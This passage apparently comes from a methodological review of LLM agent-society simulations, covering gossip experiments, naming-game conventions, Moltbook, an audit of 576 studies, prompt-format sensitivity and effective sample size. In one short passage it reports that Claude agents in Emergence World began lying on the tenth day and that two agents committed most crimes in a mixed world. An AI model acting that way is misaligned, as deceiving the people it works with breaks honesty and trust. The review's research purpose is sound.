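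The effect went in the same direction in five of six model configurations, though Claude Opus 4.8 punished only half the time. The exception was a DeepSeek model with its reasoning switched off, which gave regardless of the note. With reasoning on, the same model always punished.

Wu and Xiao then put these agents into a society, where ordinary code passed the notes around and one scripted agent always kept. In a group of 8, gossip led to ten sanctions, some of which set off further ones. In a group of 64, gossip influenced none of the 945 decisions because no agent ever faced a partner it had heard about, not because the agents had become more forgiving.

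The two groups also differed in their share of defectors. Each had one scripted defector, so an agent met the defector in about one round in 7 in the small group and one in 63 in the large one. In the larger group, each agent therefore encountered offenses less often, and offenses were also harder to hear about. Running 64 agents with eight defectors would show how much of the failure is due to gossip alone.

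The experiment used a scripted defector because gossip can't punish anybody if nobody misbehaves. When Wu and Xiao let language models play full games on their own, the agents gave almost unanimously in every round but the last, in all twelve versions of the prompt, including versions with different payoffs. So the experiment shows how gossip would travel in a society of LLM agents if some of them misbehaved, but these agents didn't produce that misbehavior on their own.

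### Five complaints or 2.5 percent

The wording of gossip can also determine whether population size matters. Wu and Xiao told agents how many participants had complained about their partner and how many participants there were, with or without the percentage. The table shows the share of agents that still gave.

| Model and number of complaints | Format | 40 participants | 200 participants | 1,000 participants |
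|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, 25 complaints | Count | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 25 complaints | Percentage added | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek with reasoning, 5 complaints | Count | 17% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek with reasoning, 5 complaints | Percentage added | 30% | 75% | 79% |

When only the number of complaints was given, the stated population made no detectable difference. When the percentage was added, the same 25 complaints ended all giving among 40 participants and almost none among 200. Gossip would therefore work at any population size if a harness reported only "25 complaints", but if it added a percentage, such as "2.5 percent", gossip would have less effect as the town grew, even though every agent heard it.

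Comparisons between the formats need some care because the complaints in the count rows were worded more mildly and each cell contains only about 24 decisions. The percentage effect also does not always appear. In an earlier test, Gemini 3.5 Flash almost always punished a partner whom 3 of 1,000 participants had complained about, even when the prompt stated that this was 0.3 percent.

### Predictions that failed

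Wu and Xiao wrote down their predictions before each test and list twelve outcomes that failed, were inconclusive, or showed that the test was badly designed. In the most informative failure, they predicted that three complaints would have the same effect on Claude Sonnet 5 whatever the stated population, even with percentages. The prediction failed on all four criteria. At 200 and 1,000 participants, every agent that read the complaints gave, compared with 79 percent of those that read nothing. The agents may have taken only three complaints among 1,000 participants as evidence of a good reputation.

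For DeepSeek, they predicted that giving would rise with the stated population, reaching 40 percent at 40 participants and 68 percent at 200. The results were 50 and 71 percent. The prediction counts as a success, but the allowed error was 20 points either way, and the predicted values lay between two extremes that earlier tests had suggested.

Wu and Xiao's predictions about other researchers' code had mixed results. In an existing library for simulating cooperation, they correctly predicted all twenty values they had recorded beforehand, but the program has no randomness, so this mainly shows that they read the code correctly. For a published model of agents with limited memory, they predicted the shape of the decline correctly but placed the failure point too low by a factor of 2 to 2.5. That estimate is accurate enough to help choose which population sizes to test, but not to replace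 the test. They kept the log of predictions themselves and did not register it independently.

### A model that changes under the same name

Wu and Xiao found that the share of uninformed agents who gave moved from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although they were using the same model name. If a researcher ran the small groups on Monday and the large ones on Friday, a shift like this would look like an effect of population size. Wu and Xiao avoided this problem by making each comparison within one version of a model. Most effects kept the same direction across versions, but one strong response to percentages appeared in one version and not in another.

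*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two causes. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but delivers it differently, and in product drift, it replaces or removes the model behind the name. The reply looks the same either way. Requesting a fixed version doesn't rule out version drift. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from one fixed version in June and August. The model reasoned before answering in 59 percent of cases in June and in all cases in August. Part of the bias under study halved while another part stayed exactly the same, so a single average could have hidden the change.

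Researchers can guard against changes in a hosted model by alternating between population sizes, recording dates, and repeating a simple baseline question throughout. They can also run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own computers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that such a model is fixed by definition. Using one would also have removed a possible problem for Emergence World, whose 15-day runs were long enough for a hosted model to change partway through.

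### When a larger group strengthens the effect

Some effects grow with the population. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Each agent gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five games, and nobody asks the group to agree, but it nearly always settles on one word.

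A group's choice can differ from what its members would pick alone. A single Llama 3.1 agent leans toward "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63 percent of runs at the smallest of four population sizes and in every run at the largest.

Chance explains the difference between small and large groups. In a small group, a few early coincidences can decide which word wins. In a large group, the coincidences average out, and a slight bias in how the model reacts to a mixed history decides the outcome every time. Exposure doesn't shrink as the group grows, because each agent sees its own last five games whether there are 10 others or 10,000.

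Above a certain population size, then, a single run is enough to predict the next one. But researchers can only find that size by running the game many times, as Flint and colleagues did. They found that it ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. They could run so many games because two words and five remembered games allow only 1,365 possible memories. They stored the model's probabilities for each memory and never called the model during the simulation. An agent in a town has far too many possible memories for this method, so the result may not carry over to towns.

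Other studies have found different effects of group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 and found that their tendency to follow the majority stayed stable or rose slightly with size. Flint and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents that could see the whole group failed to agree once it exceeded a certain size. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) covers three games where selfish choices hurt the group, and found that populations that copied their most successful members tended toward poor results in large groups. Neither weaker gossip nor stronger bias is a general effect of a larger population, so researchers have to find out for each mechanism what information reaches the agent and how the model reacts to it.

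### Predicting a thousand agents from one

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried to predict a population's behavior from the responses of a single agent. Each of their 1,000 agents, which run on the small open-weight model mistral:7b, sees a political post and how many of the accounts it follows have shared it, then decides whether to share it too. The researchers asked the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of those accounts that had shared the post.

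An agent that saw 2 of 10 accounts share a post shared it at most 1 percent of the time. An agent that saw 20 of 100 accounts share it did so between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. In both cases 20 percent of the accounts had shared the post, so an agent's response depends on the number of accounts it sees as well as the percentage that shared.

Each new share among an agent's contacts gives it another chance to join in. If its probability of sharing is 0.1 when one contact has shared, 0.2 after two and 0.3 after three, the probability that it has shared by then is

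1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.50

With these probabilities, Baumann and Starnini closely predicted how far posts spread in the full simulations and how many initial sharers a post needed to take off. When they averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts, the predictions were wrong and mostly overstated the spread. In a network with a few very popular accounts, only 11 percent of agents had ten or more contacts, but their contact numbers covered 94 percent of the range that went into the average.

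This qualifies Itkin's finding that agents who react to their neighbors are the hardest to replace with formulas. A formula can replace such agents if it includes the number of neighbors and the agents have no memory. Baumann and Starnini say the agreement between formula and agents is expected, because their agents decide only on what the prompt shows them. Smallville's agents remember who invited them and whether they like that person, and nobody has measured how agents' decisions depend on those details.

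### Moltbook: millions of accounts and little influence

The largest test of whether size alone produces a society took place outside any simulation, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there while their human owners watch. The site has no map, so agents don't need to be near each other to talk.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether taking part changes agents. They compared each agent's next ten posts with the most and least popular of its previous ten. If agents learned from votes, their posts should have moved toward the popular ones, but they moved no more than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more similar to it either. No group of influential agents lasted from day to day. The researchers also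 posted 45 requests for recommendations of notable users or posts, and only one received an answer with valid references.

Li and colleagues conclude that scale and dense interaction are not enough for socialization, but their data support a narrower claim. The data end on February 8, less than two weeks after Moltbook opened, and human communities also need time to develop norms. The platform had about 2.6 million registered agents, but only 38,830 had posted anything, and two accounts wrote almost a fifth of all comments. There was also no smaller version of Moltbook for comparison, so the study can't show the effect of population size.

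*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 days of activity and offers a simpler explanation. A typical agent wakes up every 30 minutes, downloads a checklist from Moltbook, and works through it. In their data, 91.4 percent of authors never returned to their own threads. An agent that doesn't see the replies to its post can't learn from them, so in Wu and Xiao's terms exposure was close to zero. Li and colleagues say the agents had memory, but Zerhoudi and colleagues say they kept none between sessions.

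Moltbook resembles human platforms in some ways. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found that among about 185,000 active agents, a few accounts and posts attracted most of the activity, and interest in a post faded over time much as it does among people. But these patterns can arise in many ways. For example, a site that shows popular posts to more visitors could produce them even if no agent ever learned from another.

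Moltbook's operators changed the instructions six times during those 40 days, which gave Zerhoudi and colleagues something close to an experiment. Agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Adding a step that tells agents to go back and read the replies to their own posts would show whether they can influence each other once they see those replies.

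## An audit of 576 studies: do the results survive better controls?

Moltbook's agents mostly did what their checklist told them to do. *The PIMMUR Principles*, last revised in September 2026, examines published simulations of social behavior for this weakness and several others. The auditors searched four databases for papers from December 2022 to May 2026 and found 576 studies in 350 papers. They scored each study on six tests, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The last column leaves out studies they couldn't score.

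| Test | What a study needs | Example of a failure | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents that differ from one another | Agents have a name and a number of friends, but no personality or background | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents whose output affects other agents | A lone agent reads that ten others chose option A | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents that keep information between rounds | Each agent acts only once | 83.5% |
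| Minimal control | A prompt that doesn't push toward the result | The prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | An experiment that models don't recognize | Models that see the prompt can name the Prisoner's Dilemma | 37.7% |
| Realism | A comparison with human data | The only benchmark is a mathematical theory | 36.1% |

Of the 576 studies, 91.1 percent failed at least one test and only 14 passed all six. Most studies have distinct agents that interact and remember, so the failures are mostly in control, awareness and comparison with people.

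An instruction violates minimal control if the simulation could run without it but the reported effect would probably disappear. The line in Project Sid's job prompt that told agents to keep their subgoal is a likely example. The auditors couldn't rerun 576 simulations, so they had six LLM judges read the prompts. On average the judges found violations in 50.6 percent of the prompts, but the rate was 72 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 27 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most lenient judge. When the auditors rated 33 simulations themselves, the judges agreed with them only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judges often objected to personality descriptions, which the auditors accepted. The 50.6 percent average is therefore a rough estimate of how many prompts violate minimal control.

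To test for unawareness, the auditors showed six models each simulation's instructions and asked them to name the social phenomenon that the user was studying, which they did correctly in 65.2 percent of cases. This measures how recognizable an experiment is, not whether the agents in it noticed anything. The question presupposes an experiment, and the six models date from 2026, while many of the simulations ran on older ones. In a pilot with 39 papers, earlier models had recognized 50.8 percent, and the auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That may be true, but the two figures come from different sets of papers.

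Neutral wording doesn't prevent models from recognizing a study. The auditors point to the experiment with scarce energy on a grid. Its prompts gave agents no goal of staying alive, but it resembles Sugarscape so closely that models can easily infer what it is about.

Missing information also affects the percentages. Some papers publish only part of their prompts or link to an empty code repository, and the auditors leave such a study out of any test they can't score. Their figures imply that the two tests that depend on prompts cover about 475 of the 576 studies. Of these, 222 passed minimal control, or 46.7 percent. The rate across all 576 would be between 38.5 percent, if the other 101 studies all failed, and 56.1 percent, if they all passed. The auditors call their rates upper bounds because they think researchers who leave out a detail are more likely to have a problem with it.

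The auditors put Smallville in a category of ten studies called open-ended agent societies, which also includes work on Moltbook. Every study in the category that they could score had distinct agents, real interaction and memory. Seven of eight passed on unawareness, probably because an open-ended town has no single hypothesis for a model to recognize. Only three of eight passed on minimal control, and none met the human-data test, so none has the comparison with human data needed to support a claim about people. This matters much less for a study like Emergence World, because the auditors don't apply their principles to research on how groups of AI agents behave in their own right.

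### Five experiments run again

The auditors also reran five published experiments with better controls. They picked papers that had released their code, had problems with control or awareness, and made claims about human behavior. These five reruns therefore can't show what share of all 576 studies would change in the same way.

| Experiment | Main change | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
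| Fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believed the story at the end | 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents inferred relationships from conversation | 60.7% of outcomes were "balanced" | 34.4% |
| Telephone game | No instruction to be accurate | Messages lost their meaning slowly | Messages lost it faster |
| Following the crowd | Conversation instead of a list of others' answers | Agents switched answers more often | Agents switched less often |
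| Making friends | Conversation instead of friend counts | A few agents became very popular | Same pattern |

The fake news experiment is the clearest case of a built-in outcome. Thirty agents discussed a false story for 20 rounds, and the original prompt told them to be more inclined to believe information that matched their existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share of believers fell by 23 points (95 percent interval 11.5 to 35.1) over 18 runs per version. Agents often asked for independent verification before accepting a claim, but a third of them still believed the story. When the auditors reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, the gap was 16 points.

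In the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message along a chain, and the original prompt asked them to do so "as accurately as possible." Without those words, meaning decayed faster, by about 0.011 per step on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The auditors list message decay among the effects that vanish or reverse under better controls, but here it became stronger, because the instruction had been making the agents more accurate.

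The crowd experiment tested whether an agent gives up its own answer to a multiple-choice question when others disagree. The odds of switching were 1.54 times as high in the original version, where the agent read a list of the others' answers, as in the new one, where it talked to them. If 30 percent of agents switched after a conversation, for example, about 40 percent would have switched after reading the list. Replacing the list with a conversation therefore reduced switching moderately. A list of answers is also realistic in some settings, such as online polls.

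The friendship result held up. Agents joined a network one at a time and each chose up to three friends. In the original, newcomers saw how many friends everyone had, but in the new version they instead chatted with every existing member and formed an impression. A few agents still collected far more friends than the rest, and over five runs the distribution of friend counts was statistically indistinguishable from the original.

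This control required a smaller population than the 2,500 agents in the original experiment. If every newcomer talks to every member, 300 agents need 44,850 conversations and 2,500 need more than three million, so the auditors stopped at 300.

### Whether recognizing an experiment changes it

The auditors argue that agents who recognize an experiment act out the textbook result. Their main evidence is the friends-and-enemies experiment, which tests the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that relationships among three people tend toward balance, as when two friends share an enemy. The original prompt told each agent how the other two got along, then asked whether its own opinion of one of them would be positive or negative. Agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When they instead had to infer the relationships from conversation, the share of balanced groups fell by 26 percentage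 points. Agents would befriend two agents who were enemies of each other, remark on the awkwardness, and keep both friendships.

But hiding the relationships removes information the agents need, as well as the clue to the theory. An agent that isn't told its two acquaintances are enemies has no reason to take sides, whether or not its model was trained on Heider's work. The new version also used software to rate the sentiment of the agents' written descriptions, whereas the original required them to answer "positive" or "negative".

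The auditors then added their changes step by step. Conversation alone made almost no difference, and giving the agents personalities lowered the balanced share by 14 points. Adding unawareness brought the total drop to 26 points, so unawareness seems to account for about 12, some of which may be due to missing information.

The auditors also criticized the friendship experiment for revealing its theory, that newcomers prefer people who already have many friends. In this case, though, the pattern remained after they removed the clue. An experiment can therefore be easy to recognize and still produce a result that doesn't depend on recognition.

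A cleaner test would give every agent the same facts about who dislikes whom and name Heider's theory in the prompt for half of the runs. If the balanced share stayed the same, awareness would matter little, at least for models that hadn't already guessed the theory. Another test could use a model that can't have read about the experiment. The auditors suggest models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B. These models are much smaller than current ones, so a different result could also reflect weaker abilities.

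### Did the agents invent a convention or remember one?

Recall from training is also central to a dispute about the naming game, the word-matching game that Flint and colleagues used to study group size. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), gave 24 agents a choice of ten letters. The program repeatedly paired two agents at random. The scoring and the five-game memory were the same as in the later study, and the prompt described a game between two players without mentioning a population. Whole populations still settled on a single letter, usually by about the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 agents did the same.

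Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, replied that models recalling their training data would produce the same behavior. They gave each of 14 models the rules of the game ten times and asked what it resembled, what to do after a success, and how it would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge.

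Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the program makes agents keep only the last word they matched on, so repeating it is trivial. They doubt that disguising the game would help, since its structure would still be recognizable. Researchers would need a completely new game or strict control over the model's training data.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, the original team (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) asked models whether they were playing against one player or a population, and every answer was one player. An agent that believed this would stick to its first successful letter, so if one pair settled on F and another on J, the population would never agree. The team also defends the rule about matched words as a standard part of naming games, and adds that the rule treats all words alike, so it can't explain why some win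 more often.

The team's own data give another reason to doubt that simple habits are enough. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 kept their letter after a match 99.4 percent of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3 percent of the time. If they always did so, a Q player and an M player who met would both switch, leaving one of each, and two players with the same letter would both keep it. The number of Q players would never change, so a mixed population would never reach consensus.

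Agreement must therefore depend on how agents react to longer histories. One mechanism, proposed in *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), is that models tend to repeat whatever word makes up most of their memory, and larger models do so more strongly.

A bias also appears with longer histories. Before the first game, the Llama 3.1 agents had no significant preference between the two letters. But an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M picked M next in 85 percent of cases, while an agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q picked Q in only 45 percent. Small asymmetries like this make one letter win more often, and it is hard to see how knowledge of coordination games would produce them.

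In the team's experiments, agents that always played a different letter could overturn an established consensus once they made up 2 to 67 percent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. The team also argues, less convincingly, that agents following a known strategy would have kept the winning letter. But anyone who understands coordination games would also switch once enough partners were playing something else.

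Recall could thus help explain why agents agree, but it doesn't easily explain which letter they agree on. Even agreement doesn't seem to require a recognizable scoring rule, because *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reports consensus in a naming game with no stated rewards. Other parts of the prompt could still make the game recognizable.

How much recall from training matters depends on the claim. Deployed AI agents bring their training with them, so a group of them that agrees on a word has a convention, wherever the tendency came from. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they are studying populations of AI agents, not using them as stand-ins for people. Recall is a bigger problem for showing how human conventions form, although it affects people too. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination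 games.

Population size also creates a problem of construct validity. One criterion in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) is that a norm could have turned out differently, so repeated runs should sometimes settle on different words. Flint and colleagues found that above a certain population size, groups always settle on the same word. A word could therefore count as a norm in a group of 24 but not in a group of 10,000, even though each agent responds to its memory in the same way in both.

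### One persona in three formats

Results can also depend on choices that researchers hardly notice. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. Every persona described a strategic agent that aims to maximize its payoff, but the researchers wrote it as prose, bullet points or a table. In pairs of GPT-5.2 agents, those given bullet points cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given prose.

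The researchers also had single agents play against a program that always cooperates. Against it, cooperating earns 3 points per round and defecting earns 5. Agents with the table earned 2 points more per round than agents with the prose, the largest gap possible, so the prose agents must have cooperated almost every time and the table agents almost never.

Changing the format moved cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2, so a researcher who tested only the DeepSeek model would have concluded that format doesn't matter.

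The team made similar changes to a simulated social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied for 15 rounds. They measured how much of the interaction was between agents on the same side. They ran each condition in both simulations 30 times.

| What changed | Simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persona in bullet points instead of prose | Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation 76 points lower |
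| Moral wording of the same rules | Prisoner's Dilemma | More cooperation |
| How the prompt presents past rounds | Prisoner's Dilemma | Mostly less than 10 points |
| More like-minded connections at the start | Social network | Same-side interaction up from 46% to 54% |
| Which side holds the best-connected positions | Social network | Between 69% and 76% |
| Ten posts in the feed instead of five | Social network | Up from 54% to 57% |
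| How often agents are active, or how far back they remember | Social network | No significant change |

Some of these changes should affect the outcome. A network with more like-minded connections should produce more like-minded conversations, and researchers who find this learn when their claim holds. But no theory of cooperation predicts an effect from formatting such as bullet points, so a result that depends on it is about how a particular model responds to a prompt.

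The 76 points are probably near the upper end of what formatting can do. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one defection can lead to another, so a small push can move a pair from steady cooperation to steady defection. A town where agents cook, talk and run errands may have fewer points where a small push has such a large effect, but it has many more places where wording could matter. Neither of the two simulations has a map or lets agents move.

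Ye and colleagues suggest light checks for a simulation that only explores what might happen, and stronger ones for a claim about why it happens or what a government should do. They also recommend testing several model families before making claims about "LLM agents" in general.

Their list of choices to vary includes population size, although they kept it fixed in each of their own simulations. Such an audit also costs more with a larger population. Comparing three persona formats with 30 runs each takes 90 runs. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, simulating one day in each run would cost about $380 in total with Smallville's 25 agents and about $7,700 with 500.

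## Comparing the cases: agents, runs, duration and the game world

Ye and colleagues could run every condition 30 times because their largest simulation had 100 agents and lasted 15 rounds. Simulated towns cost far more per run, and their designers have spent their budgets very differently.

| Society | Agents per world | Duration | Runs per condition | Model | Control condition | Comparison with people |
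|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 25 | 2 game days | 1 | GPT-3.5 | None for the town itself | Interview answers by crowdworkers |
| Project Sid, villages | 29 or 30 | 20 minutes | 3 (jobs), 4 (taxes) | GPT-4o | Modules removed, frozen constitution | None |
| Project Sid, large world | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 | GPT-4o | None | None |
| AgentSociety, social experiments | Up to 1,000 | From 2 days to 24 steps, probably months | 1 where stated | DeepSeek-V3 in the speed tests | Untreated group in most | Mostly direction of effects |
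| Emergence World | 10 | Up to 15 days | "Several", 1 published | Four models and a mix | Same town on other models | None |

### What a fixed budget buys

Project Sid's large world ran 500 agents for two and a half hours, a total of 1,250 agent-hours. A twenty-minute job village used ten agent-hours, so the same agent time would have been enough for 125 villages. Altera ran three per version. Such short runs could not have replaced the large world for every purpose, because priests need time to walk between towns. But ten worlds of 50 agents, each lasting two and a half hours, would have used the same agent time.

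Emergence World had the smallest population and the longest runs. If all ten agents survive for 15 days, a run totals 3,600 agent-hours, though these agents were much less busy than Altera's. Kade, an agent in the all-Claude world, took about five actions an hour. The long run was useful because the Claude agents' lies appeared only on the tenth day. But a longer run still covers only one town, and two agents committed most of the crimes in the mixed world.

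Simulations with large headline populations have usually had fewer runs. AgentSociety's 10,000 agents completed five rounds of decisions in a speed test. Among these five societies, published results cover several runs only for the villages of about 30 agents.

### What 500 agents are worth

Suppose a researcher asks 500 agents in one world whether a tax is fair. They have been talking to each other, so their answers contain less information than 500 separate opinions would. Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula that Leslie Kish published in 1965, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies it to teams of LLM agents:

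effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of agents and m the number in each world. The correlation ρ measures how much more alike two agents from the same world are than two agents from different worlds. At 0 they are no more alike, and at 1 all the agents in a world give the same answer. If ρ is 0.05, 500 agents in one world count as

500 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.05) ≈ 19

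independent agents. Spread over ten worlds of 50, they count as about 145. Adding agents to a single world hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 20 in this case. Ten thousand agents would also count as 20.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) estimated ρ in an experiment without a map. Eight copies of a Qwen model received private briefs about how to divide a public budget and talked in pairs for 30 rounds. Each copy filled in the same short personality questionnaire before and after. The estimates of ρ for the questionnaire ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, but they are rough because each comes from only a handful of runs. At ρ = 0.13, eight agents provide about as much evidence as four independent ones.

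The table shows what 500 agents are worth in different designs.

| Design | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.13 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 world of 500 | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 worlds of 100 | 84 | 36 | 5 |
| 10 worlds of 50 | 145 | 68 | 10 |
| 20 worlds of 25 | 227 | 121 | 20 |
| 50 worlds of 10 | 345 | 230 | 50 |

The last column applies to claims about a whole society, such as whether a village adopted a tax. For these claims, only the number of worlds counts.

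Zheng and colleagues conclude that interaction makes agents stop being independent, but their main result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Copies that had talked to each other changed their questionnaire answers more than copies that had only read the briefs. Copies that spent 30 rounds writing to themselves showed about three-quarters of that increase, and the remaining difference could be chance. Writing a lot of text can change an agent without making it more like its neighbors. Better evidence is that agents in the same group grew more alike in how they worded their beliefs when they talked, but not when they wrote alone.

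The correlation may also fall as a town grows, since most residents of a large town never meet. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* lets ρ shrink as the group gets larger. Suppose ρ is 0.05 in a world of 50 and falls with the square root of the population. In a world of 500 it would be 0.016, and the 500 agents would count as 56 independent ones. That is much more than the 19 at a constant ρ of 0.05, but well below the 145 from ten worlds of 50.

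### Why one world has no margin of error

Calculating even the figure of 19 requires a value for ρ, which a single world can't provide. Researchers estimate ρ by comparing the variation among agents within a world with the variation between worlds. If 60 percent of the agents in one world pay a tax, researchers can't tell from that world alone whether other runs would end at 55 and 65 percent or at 10 and 90, even if it has 10,000 agents rather than 25.

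Some researchers calculate error bars from a single run. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) ran most of its tests only once per condition to save computing, and estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of the agents. The resulting error bars show how much a result depends on which agents the researchers count. In a large world they would be narrow even if another run ended completely differently. When the study had several runs, it drew random runs first and then agents within them, which accounts for both kinds of variation.

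Park and colleagues never reran Smallville for their ablations because the towns would have diverged. But researchers need to know how far identical towns diverge before they can attribute a difference to an ablation.

A few runs provide only limited evidence. A permutation test compares two conditions by counting how many ways of dividing the runs into two groups would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and swapping the two groups always gives an equally large difference. The p-value, the probability of such a difference if the condition had no effect, therefore can't fall below 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10. For a pattern that appears in every run, the last column of the next table gives the lowest true frequency at which this would still happen one time in twenty.

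| Runs per condition | Lowest possible p-value | Lowest plausible frequency of a pattern seen in every run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 74% |
| 30 | Practically zero | 90% |

Project Sid's job experiment is in the second row and its tax experiment in the third. Tests that assume a particular distribution of outcomes can give lower p-values, and a difference as stark as the one between the job villages is fairly convincing without any test. But three villages with varied jobs could still come from a process that produces varied jobs less than half the time.

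To support a general claim, runs also have to start from different conditions. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how groups of agents come to share opinions, each of three random seeds fixes the agents' dispositions, starting opinions and network. The study therefore doesn't treat results that share a seed as independent replications. The three reruns of Smallville also shared a starting point, since they all used the same residents, so a claim about towns in general would need runs of new towns.

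*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) has a better design. It ran a 30-day simulation of a technology forum 30 times and compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum Voat. The researchers could therefore compare the variation in the simulated and real forums as well as their averages.

### When a large population is worth its cost

Many small worlds are better for testing whether a law changes payments, whether removing a module changes jobs, or whether agents running on one model commit more crimes than agents running on another. These effects can appear among 10 to 30 agents, and the main uncertainty is how often they do.

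Some questions need a large population, such as how towns influence each other, which was the best reason for Project Sid's large world. Six towns of 33 agents, with travelers between them, can show whether a custom spreads from one town to another. But the towns are not six independent runs, because the travelers and priests connect them.

A second case is rare agents who have to find each other. Suppose one agent in 200 wants to start a theater, and starting one takes two such agents. A town of 500 has a 71 percent chance of containing at least two of them. If the researcher splits the same 500 agents into twenty separate towns of 25, the chance that at least one town contains two is only 13 percent. The large town has this advantage only if the two can meet, so its size matters less if agents never leave their own streets.

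The third is critical mass, the share of a group that has to change before the rest follow. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming games, it was as low as 2 percent for some models and words. A group of 24 is too small to measure a threshold that low, because a single agent is already 4 percent of the group. Measuring it to the nearest percentage point takes at least 100 agents and several runs at each share.

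Researchers still have to run the large world more than once in all three cases. If they can do only a few large runs, they can use small worlds first to find out which conditions are worth testing.

### What the map contributed

None of these teams repeated a social experiment without its map. The closest comparison is a test in which Zhang and colleagues removed AgentSociety's city map. The agents' movements became much less realistic, but the test measured travel, where a map obviously matters. AgentSociety's experiments on gun control and the Xuzhou scandal ran on online messages, so a text-only version would very probably have produced the same results.

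Location played a limited role in AgentSociety's experiment on greener travel. A poster cost 1,000 units of a team's 100,000-unit budget and reached only the agents who passed it, while an announcement cost 10,000 and reached the whole city. Piao and colleagues compare the teams by the kinds of norms they appealed to, not by how they spread the message, so their analysis doesn't show whether location mattered.

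In Smallville, the map limited who heard about Isabella's party, but the important factor seems to be limited contact, which doesn't require a map. Itkin's simplified version had no streets, and the news still reached about 11 agents, compared with 13 in the original. The prompt for choosing an agent's destination probably also makes chance meetings rarer, because it includes a preference for staying in the current area if the activity is possible there.

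Isabella's interest in the party came from her description and doesn't depend on the town either. In *Generalized Multi-agent Social Simulation Framework*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) put Isabella, Maria and Klaus into a text-only discussion of contaminated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Isabella worried about the oceans, then said she should check which customers were coming in for Valentine's Day. This was one short conversation, not a controlled comparison, but it shows how much a profile can shape a character's behavior in a different setting.

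Smallville also had few physical rules. When Isabella makes espresso, the program prompts the language model for the coffee machine's new state, and the model returns "brewing coffee". *IndoorWorld* (2025) criticizes this kind of environment as unsuitable for studying how people share resources, because agents can eat when there is no food. In *SocialGrid* (2026), a test of planning and social reasoning, doors and other agents can block an agent's way. Minecraft also has real obstacles and inventories, but some of Project Sid's social results relied on them more than others.

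- **Jobs.** The judge assigned job titles from the agents' written goals. Agents that saw the same summaries of each other's plans in a text-only version would probably have received similar titles. Minecraft added evidence that the agents acted on their goals.
- **Taxes.** The agents had little use for their goods, so a text-only version with a simple account for each agent would probably have shown payments following the law too. It would have missed one detail that *Project Sid* reports. In several runs, an agent who was a guard chose to stand by the chests between tax seasons while the others gathered resources elsewhere.
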